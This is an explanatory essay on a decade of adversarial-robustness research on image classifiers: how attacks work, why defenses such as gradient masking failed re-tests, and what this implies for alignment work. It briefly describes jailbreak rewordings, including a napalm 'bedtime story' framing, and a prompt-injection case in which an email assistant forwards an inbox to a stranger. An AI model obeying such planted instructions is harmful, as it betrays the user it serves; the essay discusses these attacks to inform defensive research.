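# What a decade of unsolved adversarial robustness teaches about choosing problems in AI alignment

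## What is adversarial robustness, and why do alignment researchers cite its history?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps behaving as intended when someone searches for inputs that make it fail. Most of the early research concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a label, such as "tabby cat", with a confidence score. Good classifiers label most ordinary pictures correctly but fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output. The alteration to a picture can be so slight that a person comparing the two versions sees no difference.

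The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a tabby cat. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Anish Athalye gave the photograph to Inception v3, a Google image classifier, which labeled it correctly. Athalye then arbitrarily chose a wrong label, "guacamole", and ran a short program that adjusted the picture in 100 small steps to make the classifier choose that label. The program could change each color value by at most 2/255 of its full range in total. The altered picture looked the same as the original, but the classifier labeled it guacamole with high confidence.

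The group labsix, which made the cat picture, reported in *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) that rotating it slightly brought the correct label back. The group then built examples that kept working when rotated, zoomed or blurred, including a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier labeled "rifle" from every viewpoint.

Two groups had found the underlying method independently in 2013. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". The paper studied deep neural networks, which had just begun to do very well at recognizing objects. For every picture they tried, the researchers found a nearly identical one that the network got wrong. (One of these networks, AlexNet, labeled all of its altered photographs printed in the paper "ostrich".) The network got none of the deliberately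 altered handwritten digits right, but it still got half right when random noise about 16 times as large left the digits hardly readable. The altered digits also caused errors in other models, even ones trained on different data, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models.

The other group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, came from computer security. Their 2013 paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (online copy 2017), describes attacks on programs that detect malicious PDF files. They lowered the detector's suspicion score step by step and found such detectors easy to evade. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces early instances of the idea to 1988 and to attacks on simple spam filters in 2004. The 2013 papers added a general method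 that also works on neural networks.

### The attacker's problem

That recipe is an optimization problem. Let x be the original input, y its correct label and f the model. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and D measures how far the altered input x′ lies from the original. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{x' \,:\, D(x,\,x') \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'),\, y\big)$$

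The attacker searches all inputs within a distance ε of the original, as measured by D, for the one on which the model does worst. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, D is often the largest change to any single color value, so a budget of 2/255 lets the attacker change every color value by up to that much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the model's worst-case loss, averaged over many inputs, as one standard measure of robustness.

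Attackers solve the problem approximately, with the same tool that developers use to train the model. Developers train by gradient descent, in which a program computes whether a small increase in each of the model's internal weights would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input instead. The attacker's program computes whether a small increase in each of the picture's color values would raise or lower the loss on the correct label, then moves each value slightly in the direction that raises it. It pulls any value that has left the permitted range back to the edge, and repeats.

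An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss on that answer instead, as Athalye did with the cat. The loss figures in that post imply that the probability of "guacamole" rose from about 1.5% around the tenth step to 56% around the twentieth and 97% around the thirtieth.

It is less obvious why such small changes should be enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that one can check by hand on a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose that a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". A small color picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three color values per pixel, has 3,072 inputs. Let each run from 0 to 1, and let the average weight be 0.01 in absolute size. The attacker changes every input by 8/255, or about 0.03, lowering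 it where the weight is positive and raising it where the weight is negative. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them move it the same way:

$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96$$

A picture that scored 0.5 as a cat now scores about −0.46 and is classified as a dog. If the attacker had chosen each direction by tossing a coin, most of the changes would have canceled out. With every weight exactly 0.01 in size, the typical shift would have been about 0.017, too little to change the label. Random noise is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do. An attacker can also shift the score further when there are more inputs, because the budget per input stays fixed. The cat photograph had 268,203 inputs, and at the same average weight even Athalye's smaller budget could shift a linear score by about 21.

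Goodfellow and colleagues tried the calculation on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on altered ones. That budget is far larger than 8/255, though people can still read the digits. The explanation is exact for linear models, but it was a hypothesis that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Goodfellow and colleagues supported this hypothesis by showing that a single step of this kind made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

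### Threat models, defenses and how to score them

A defense is a training method, filter or design meant to make such attacks fail. No defense can stop everything, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's weights, or replace the cat with a photograph of guacamole, which the classifier would label correctly. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense, arguing that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker who exceeds the stated limits may learn something useful about the model but has not broken the defense.

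The choice of threat model depends on the application. The budget in the cat example stands in for the requirement that a person should notice nothing. That requirement doesn't apply to malware, because no one looks at the file's raw contents and the attacker only needs the file to still do its damage. In the PDF study, removing content was not feasible, so the attacker had to add it. Because threat models differ in these ways, comparing two attack success rates (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the output sought) tells us little unless the threat models match. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes this point about attacks on AI systems that act in the physical world.

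Researchers mainly classify an attacker's knowledge as white-box access, where the attacker sees the model's internals, or black-box access, where the attacker sees only its outputs. The gradient recipe needs white-box access, but black-box attackers can work around this. Biggio and colleagues described one way in 2013, which is to collect similar data, train a substitute model on it, attack the substitute, and use the result on the real target. This works to the extent that adversarial examples carry over from one model to another, and Szegedy's group found that some do. Researchers still usually test defenses under white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defense that withstands a white-box attacker should also withstand a black-box one, though the converse does not hold.

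Researchers score defenses by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The model that told 3s from 7s had an ordinary accuracy of 98.4% and a robust accuracy of about 1%. Anyone can estimate ordinary accuracy by running the model on a few thousand pictures, but true robust accuracy depends on the worst input within the budget, which is usually infeasible to find exactly except in simple cases such as the linear one. Researchers therefore report accuracy under the attacks they ran, which is an upper bound on true robust accuracy because a better attack may find errors that those attacks missed.

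Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive attacks as the most important part of any evaluation. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. Existing attacks were developed against existing defenses, so if they fail against a new one, the cause may be a weakness in the attacks rather than the strength of the defense.

### From image classifiers to alignment

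Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. For the large language models behind today's chatbots, part of that work is training a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making weapons, while still helping with everything else.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. The user may put the request inside a story, assign the model a role, or append a string of odd characters found by automated search.

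In a prompt injection the user is the victim. Someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. An assistant asked to summarize an inbox might come across a message telling it to forward the inbox to a stranger, and do so. (Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and use the shorter term for a wider class of attacks, in which untrusted text gets joined to a trusted prompt.)

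A language model that refuses a plain request but answers a reworded one behaves much like an image classifier that recognizes a photograph but fails on a slightly altered copy. Both do well on the inputs people ordinarily try, yet someone who searches can find a similar input on which they do badly. The analogy is loose, because a picture of a cat has one correct label and a measurable distance from its altered copy, whereas no agreed formula determines when an answer becomes forbidden or when a rewording becomes a different question. Still, if alignment requires good behavior on the worst input and not just the typical one, then researchers on image classifiers have been working on a simpler version of the same problem since 2013.

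Nicholas Carlini made this comparison to alignment researchers on July 21, 2024, at a workshop in Vienna held just before the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. The workshop drew 129 participants from universities, companies, governments and nonprofits, according to the organizers' summary, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). Carlini, a security researcher who had spent years breaking other people's published defenses, began the talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, by professing to be among the people in the room who knew least about alignment. Carlini then offered the history of adversarial machine learning as a "cautionary tale".

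Carlini's talk opened with a chatbot that refuses to explain how to end all humans, and with the many rewordings that get such questions answered anyway. In one, the user reminisces about a mother who read out the recipe for napalm at bedtime. Carlini then showed an image that a classifier labeled a cat with 88% confidence and, after an adversarial change, guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini granted that no one is going to turn cats into guacamole, and that the picture matters only because it shows how easily models fail. By Carlini's count, the field had since produced over nine thousand papers and made very limited progress. Alignment researchers face a harder problem, perhaps with less time, and should choose their problems with that record in mind.

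Others have since drawn different conclusions from the same record. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, hold that researchers went wrong by defending the model in isolation, against attackers with unrealistically generous access. They would put more effort into system-level mitigation, which means protections around the model such as filters, account limits, logging or restricted permissions. Others call for stricter evaluation. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that lax testing has often held back progress even on "toy" problems. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues for the objectives its title describes. The call for better testing predates the talk, as Carlini was first author of the 2019 evaluation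 guide, which included a checklist.

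## How much did a decade of research achieve?

Researchers published a great many papers on adversarial examples. Carlini's running list of them held 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement by a Waseda University research group that now continues the list. The count had passed 1,000 by November 2019, when Carlini (2018) last updated a reading guide for newcomers, and Carlini put it at over nine thousand in the July 2024 talk. If that figure came from the same list, more than a quarter of the entries date from the 14 months after the talk. The list is unfiltered and includes attacks and theory as well as defenses, so not every entry is an attempt to fix the problem.

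The robust accuracy of the best models is a better measure of progress. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up a public leaderboard, RobustBench, because thousands of papers had left it unclear which defenses worked. They run one standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every model, and lower a model's score when someone finds a stronger attack. They generally exclude defenses that use randomness or give an attacker no gradient to follow, since these often hinder the attack without making the model more robust.

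The leaderboard's best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel color pictures in ten categories such as "horse" and "truck", with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Another uses ImageNet, a set of much larger photographs in 1,000 categories, with a budget of 4/255. The table gives the best robust accuracy for each year with a new record on either test, along with the same model's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

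| Year | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, under attack | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 94.8% | 0.0% | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% | no entry | no entry |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% | no entry | no entry |
| 2022 | no gain | no gain | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 78.6% | 59.7% |
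| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | no gain | no gain |

The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by nearly seven percentage points a year between mid-2017 and October 2020, then by less than one point in over two years. Carlini called this a plateau in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* and admitted he had been optimistic in 2020, when progress looked linear and on track to reach about 90% by 2024.

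Progress on CIFAR-10 plateaued in 2021 and 2022, but the record rose by another seven points over the next two years. Progress on ImageNet did not plateau, and the best score rose from 38% to 60% between 2020 and 2023. However, the perturbation budget for ImageNet is only half as large as for CIFAR-10. The leaderboard also has only five ImageNet defenses from before 2021, so some of the rise may come from researchers catching up on a test they had neglected.

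As of April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard had no entry later than 2024. One 2024 entry added an extra operation to the record model and scored 75.3% on the standard attacks, but a more suitable attack lowered its score to 73.1%, below that of the record model. The lack of newer entries is hard to interpret because researchers may have stopped submitting models. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked RobustBench's code in August 2025, nobody had changed the code since March.

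### Adversarial training

Most of the progress on the leaderboard came from adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they train it and teach it to classify the attacked pictures correctly. Goodfellow's group tried this in 2014 with attacks of a single step. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues used attacks of several steps and stated the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

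The part in brackets is the attacker's problem again, with δ for the change to the picture, at most ε in any color value. In the outer problem, the developer chooses weights θ to keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training pictures. In practice the training program alternates between the two problems. It takes a batch of pictures, attacks each for about ten steps, updates the weights once to lower the loss on the altered pictures, then repeats this with a new batch. It has to compute new attacks every time because the weights have changed.

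The repeated attacks greatly increase the computation needed for training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures this computation in forward passes, or single runs of the model on a picture. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three. Ten attack steps take about 20, because each requires a run forward through the model and a run back to the picture. Comparing the model's output on altered and unaltered copies and then updating the weights takes about seven more. The total is about 27, nine times as many as in an ordinary step.

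Adversarial training also lowered ordinary accuracy at first. The 2017 model classified 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 95% for an undefended model. By 2024 the gap had almost closed, but this took much more training data. The network design behind the 2020 record reached a robust accuracy of 57% without additional pictures and 66% with them. The 2024 record model was trained on 300 million pictures made by image generators, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures.

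Robustness to one kind of change does not always carry over to another. Croce and colleagues tested one undefended model and three adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model got 74% right, while the others got between 22% and 39%. Adversarial training still helps on average across many kinds of image corruption.

### Defenses with a proof

A better attack can always lower an adversarially trained model's score. Certified defenses avoid this with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the output. The best-known method for large pictures is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019. It adds different random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

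The proof rests on the fact that a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot change much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies (more than half) gets the winning label, then no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. The formula measures R as Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all color values. With σ = 0.5 and 84% of the vote, R is about 0.5. With 99% of the vote it is about 1.16.

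A program can only estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Cohen's group used 100,000 noisy copies to certify a single picture. Adding more noise lets a developer certify larger changes, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures because noise makes them harder to recognize.

Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI reviewed the results on ImageNet in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The leading method at the time, DensePure, uses an image generator to clean noisy copies of a picture before classifying them. It certified correct classification for 77.8% of pictures under changes of up to 0.5, and for 54.6% under changes of up to 1.5, which people still cannot see. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 84%, a level that undefended models had reached four years earlier. The best undefended model had reached 91%. The researchers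 call this kind of loss a "robustness tax".

These certificates are also weaker than they may seem next to the leaderboard's budget. Changing every color value of a 224-by-224 picture by 4/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 6.1, far beyond the certificates' 1.5. Models with proofs for the leaderboard's kind of budget have lost much more accuracy. RobustBench lists a 2020 model proven to classify 32.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under any change of up to 8/255 per color value, but it gets only 44.7% of unaltered pictures right. Its accuracy under attack is 32.6%, so its true robust accuracy is between 32.2% and 32.6%, an unusually narrow range for this field.

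### Would more computing power be enough?

Language models improved greatly as developers made them larger and trained them on more data, so the same approach might work for robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, tested this on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained over 200 models, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures. They then fitted curves to the results. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones, one of these curves takes the form

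$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The constant E remains however much a developer spends, and it is higher when the synthetic pictures are worse.

The curves implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. A model less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computing, beat it by about one point. A longer run set the record of 73.7%.

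The long-range forecast was much less encouraging. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, which is also about where they put human performance. Reaching human performance would take some 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024, while the record model needed a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across so many orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and it assumes that nobody finds a better training method. They concluded that progress would have to come from better algorithms and network designs. No later entry on RobustBench has beaten their record, but none has used a much larger training run, so the forecast remains untested.

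The 90% ceiling is an estimate of human accuracy on the altered pictures. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test pictures, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong, and on average they classified about 64% of them correctly. If people would have classified all the other pictures correctly, human accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%. The study is small, and that assumption probably makes the figure a little generous. The study also doesn't measure how people would do against attacks aimed at them, since these attacks targeted the network.

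The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the original label no longer fitted what a person could see. Some were unrecognizable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, as if the attack had turned a picture of one thing into a picture of another. A budget of 8/255 is therefore too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures, and part of the measured failure comes from a fault in the test.

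Removing the invalid pictures raises the model's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so the invalid pictures explain the ceiling but not why models do worse than people.

### Little to show, or real progress?

Carlini has argued for both views. A 2022 slide deck, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, compared the field with image generation. Image generators could by then produce a convincing corgi in sunglasses riding a bicycle through Times Square, while attacks on classifiers still worked much as they had in 2013. Carlini also compared the field with cryptography, where six years of work had produced a nearly perfect cipher, whereas undergraduates were still breaking newly published defenses against adversarial examples. In the 2024 talk, Carlini warned alignment researchers more bluntly that they could spend ten years and have "nothing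 to show for it".

Yet in his 2022 slides, Carlini also asked whether the field had made zero progress, and answered "Obviously not". Researchers had become very good at evaluating defenses correctly, at least when they tried hard. He found the certified results on ImageNet the most surprising achievement.

Researchers also learned something about how networks represent pictures. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network gave them a wrong label, and then trained a new network on those pictures with the wrong labels attached. The training set looked mislabeled to a person, but the new network still correctly labeled many unaltered pictures. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice. The invalid pictures in Bartoldson's study, which fooled people as well as a robust network, are evidence that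 adversarial training moves networks toward the patterns people use.

Going from 0% to 74% is substantial scientific progress, but it is much less impressive for security. An attacker can often choose which picture to alter, so a defender who needs the model to withstand every attack gets little protection. If the model has a 74% chance of withstanding the attack on each picture, and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries five pictures has a 78% chance of fooling it at least once.

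People also mean different things when they call the problem unsolved. The FAR.AI researchers would count robustness as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could still cause limited losses. For image classifiers, it is more useful to call the problem unsolved as long as small changes make the best models fail on many pictures that people still classify correctly. A problem that is unsolved in this sense may still be solvable. On the present CIFAR-10 test, a robust accuracy of about 90% would count as a solution, because people do no better on the same pictures.

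## Why did so many published defenses fail when others tested them?

Adversarial training was one of many ideas for defending image classifiers. Researchers also tried cleaning the picture before classifying it, adding randomness, redesigning the network, and training a second network to spot altered inputs. Some reported much higher robust accuracy than adversarial training had reached. When others closely examined a selection of these defenses, they found that most gave little or no protection.

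The developers had generally tested their defenses with real attacks, and the attacks had failed. Often, inputs that fooled the model still existed, but the attacker's program couldn't find them.

### Gradient masking

The most common obstacle of this kind is gradient masking, in which a defense hides the signal that attacks follow without removing the inputs that fool the model. We can see how this happens in a model with a single input.

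Suppose the input x is a brightness between 0 and 1, and the model's score is x − 0.46. A positive score again means "cat" and a negative one "dog". An input of 0.48 scores 0.02, so the model labels it a cat. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the attacker can reach any value from 0.43 to 0.53. The attacker's program uses the gradient, which here is the slope of the score. The slope is 1 everywhere, so lowering x lowers the score. The program lowers x in steps of 0.01, and at 0.45 the score is −0.01 and the label changes to "dog".

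Now suppose a developer adds a defense that rounds x to the nearest tenth before passing it to the model. Every value from 0.45 up to 0.55 becomes 0.5, which scores 0.04, so a small step from 0.48 in either direction doesn't change the score. The slope is zero, and the program has no direction to move in. It stays at 0.48 and reports that the attack failed. Yet 0.44 is still within the budget, and it rounds to 0.4, which scores −0.06 and gets the label "dog".

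The defense has moved the boundary between cat and dog from 0.46 to 0.45, so the attacker has to change the input only slightly more than before. If the boundary had started at 0.44, rounding would have moved it closer to the input. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that a robust model needs a boundary further from the input, whereas a masked model has only a different gradient.

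Evaluators can get a usable gradient back in several ways. One is to keep the rounding when computing the model's output but ignore it when computing the slope. If g is the rounding step and f the rest of the model, the evaluator uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

This works because rounding changes the input only a little, so the slope computed without rounding is nearly right. In the example, the slope is 1 again, the program steps down from 0.48, and the label flips at 0.44. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) generalizes this method to neural networks.

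An evaluator can also compare scores at points further apart. The scores at 0.43 and 0.53 are −0.06 and 0.04, which reveals the slope the rounding hid. Or the evaluator can attack a copy of the model without the rounding and try the result on the defended one. Other defenses hide the gradient with randomness, for example by resizing each picture by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so evaluators average the gradients over many draws.

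Thermometer encoding, a published defense, worked much like the rounding example. It replaced each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255. A stronger attack by Athalye and colleagues lowered this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves by itself. The model had not learned to resist that attack because the one used during training was too weak.

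In the developers' own results, the white-box attack had done worse than a black-box one, which was a warning sign. Adversarial examples made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.

### The re-tests of 2017, 2018 and 2020

By 2017, many attempts to classify altered pictures correctly had failed, so some researchers tried to detect and reject such pictures instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the idea. They first ran a strong general attack, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. Even in this easy test, six of the ten methods did much worse than their developers had believed. They then tailored an attack to each method. Five now gave no added robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

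One of these methods retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an eleventh label, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of the digits that an attacker unaware of the defense had altered to fool the original network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes on average only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the original. The network had learned to recognize the output of an attack that didn't try to evade it, so this failure did not depend on a hidden gradient.

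A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without a proof, though one described a detection method that its developers said they had not intended as a defense. Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The table compares some of the developers' results with those of the re-test. Scores are comparable only within a row because the datasets and budgets differ between rows.

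| Defense | What it does | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turns each color value into ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the picture, for example from patches of unaltered ones | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Cleans the picture with an image generator | 46% | 9% |
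| Randomization | Resizes and pads the picture at random | 33% | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on attacks made against an earlier model | 16% | 15% |

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" considered an attack that covered more of the defense's random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over random draws was enough to reduce the defended model's accuracy to zero.

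The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training. They were the 2017 method from Madry's group, which scored 47% in the re-test, and the cascade variant in the table. Their original papers reported scores well below the 80% claimed for thermometer encoding.

Developers then began to test their defenses more seriously. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none tried adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Carlini and colleagues published their evaluation guide during this period. Tramèr's group then attacked thirteen newer defenses from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most ended up no better than a baseline model. Yet ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack, according to *Are adversarial example defenses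 improving?* (Carlini, 2020).

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, was designed to mask its gradients. Each layer kept only its largest values and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture could make the output jump. The developers assumed attackers would do worse without a good gradient, and reported 50.0% accuracy when they combined the method with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 small random shifts of the picture and lowered the accuracy to 0.16%, which showed that the defense had undone nearly all the benefit of the adversarial training.

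Another defense, "The Odds are Odd", added random noise to a picture and rejected the picture if the model's scores shifted in an unusual way. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. They had tried averaging their attack over the noise, as evaluators recommend for randomized defenses, but the attack had the wrong goal. It pushed the model's confidence in the wrong label far above normal, which exposed the altered pictures. Tramèr's group also averaged over the noise, but they altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another category, and the defense caught none of the altered pictures.

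Sometimes a defense masked its gradients by accident. One took the exponential of certain numbers and then the logarithm of the result, which should leave the numbers unchanged. On a computer, these two steps made the gradients unstable, and attacks succeeded once the steps were removed.

None of these attacks needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem lay in how developers used the available tools, and that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses.

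Carlini co-wrote all three re-tests, so much of this evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. But a successful attack is easy to verify, because anyone with the model can run the altered pictures through it. Tramèr's group contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses. One team did not respond, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. Another group had independently published a very similar attack on "The Odds are Odd".

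### How representative were the failures?

All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed, but the thirteen were not a random sample, so the result doesn't show that every published defense fails. They chose defenses that each illustrated a different idea and skipped those they expected to fail in the same way, though they did not drop any defense because of how its test turned out. The 2018 re-test came closer to covering every defense, but only for one type of defense at one conference.

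For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years and found 1,652 that might describe defenses. After removing near-duplicates and papers without code, they had 211, and they could get the code of only 46 to run. By their count, researchers had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective, a small share of the total.

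The choice of which defenses to re-test could bias the failure rate in either direction. Dozens of papers propose variants of adversarial training, which has mostly held up. A re-test that takes one defense per idea will include few of them, so the failure rate per idea is higher than the rate per paper. But the re-testers mostly chose papers accepted at leading conferences, and Carlini noted that many defenses with obvious flaws never get that far. The re-tests therefore support the narrower claim that acceptance at a leading conference was poor evidence that a new kind of defense worked.

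### The Sabre case

In his 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini played a recording of a defense being broken. The defense had appeared that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which he called the top conference in computer security. The defense classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. When Carlini ran the developers' own attack on a subset of the images, accuracy rose to 100%.

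An attack that should have lowered the model's accuracy was raising it, so Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code. Accuracy then fell to 5%.

Carlini did not name the defense in the talk. It was probably Sabre, which appeared at the same conference and had already been the subject of Carlini's critical blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024). The post describes the same oddity: Sabre's developers reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% with one. But the identification isn't certain, because the code changes in the post differ from the one in the talk, and the first of them reduced the accuracy to 0%.

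The post also points out a mistake that reviewers could have caught without running any code. Sabre reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture the same uniform gray, which leaves a model guessing among ten digits, so its accuracy cannot exceed about 10%. A paper at the previous year's conference had reported that attacks with a budget of 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time, even though a budget of 1.0 is enough to replace any picture with any other.

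According to Carlini, Sabre's developers replied that accuracy rose under attack because the defense removes noise from pictures. Carlini answered that, if so, leaving the pictures unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the one they used.

After Carlini reported the first break, the developers said the code they had released was incomplete, and they added a component that the paper had not described. They said they had left it out because it was not fundamental to the method and the paper was short of space. Carlini broke the new version by changing another line. The developers then said this fix was incomplete too. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks and appealed to the conference's program chairs, but did not get the details. New code arrived in late May 2024, with about 300 lines changed. Carlini disabled one line during the attack and brought the accuracy back to 0%.

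### Why did the error recur after researchers had named it?

After the 2020 re-test, Carlini attributed the failures partly to the difficulty of evaluation. A developer who claims robustness has to show that no attack within the threat model works, but a critic can refute the claim with a single working attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares this to proving a theorem, where a wrong proof is much easier to write than a correct one.

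Carlini also blamed the way conferences choose papers. Each of the three main machine-learning conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defense papers at a time, and too few reviewers knew how to check them, so some flawed papers would get through by luck. Developers had little reason to catch the flaws first, because someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Reviewers also tended to reject defenses that claimed to work only under a restricted threat model. In Carlini's view, this rewarded papers that claimed strong results under every threat model, basically all of which were wrong.

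Outsiders also have weak incentives to test defenses, because breaking just one usually can't be published as a research contribution, as Carlini and colleagues note in the 2025 paper. Published re-tests therefore tend to cover eight or more defenses at once.

This is an insider's judgment, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, but some parts of it fit the later cases better than others. Developers clearly knew about gradient masking after 2018. Carlini complained that those who built the 2020 defenses argued at length that they were not masking gradients, and that in every case they were.

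Developers could miss gradient masking in their own defenses partly because it is hard to test for. In 2018, Athalye's group listed five warning signs of masking, such as random search finding adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, but cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test. A developer whose defense showed none of the five signs could then sincerely but wrongly declare it free of masking.

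Incentives help explain why the errors so often made defenses look stronger than they were. When an attack fails, the developer has a publishable result and a reason to stop checking, so a bug that weakened the attack is likely to go unnoticed before publication. A bug that made the attack too strong will probably get noticed, because the developer keeps working on the defense after the attack succeeds.

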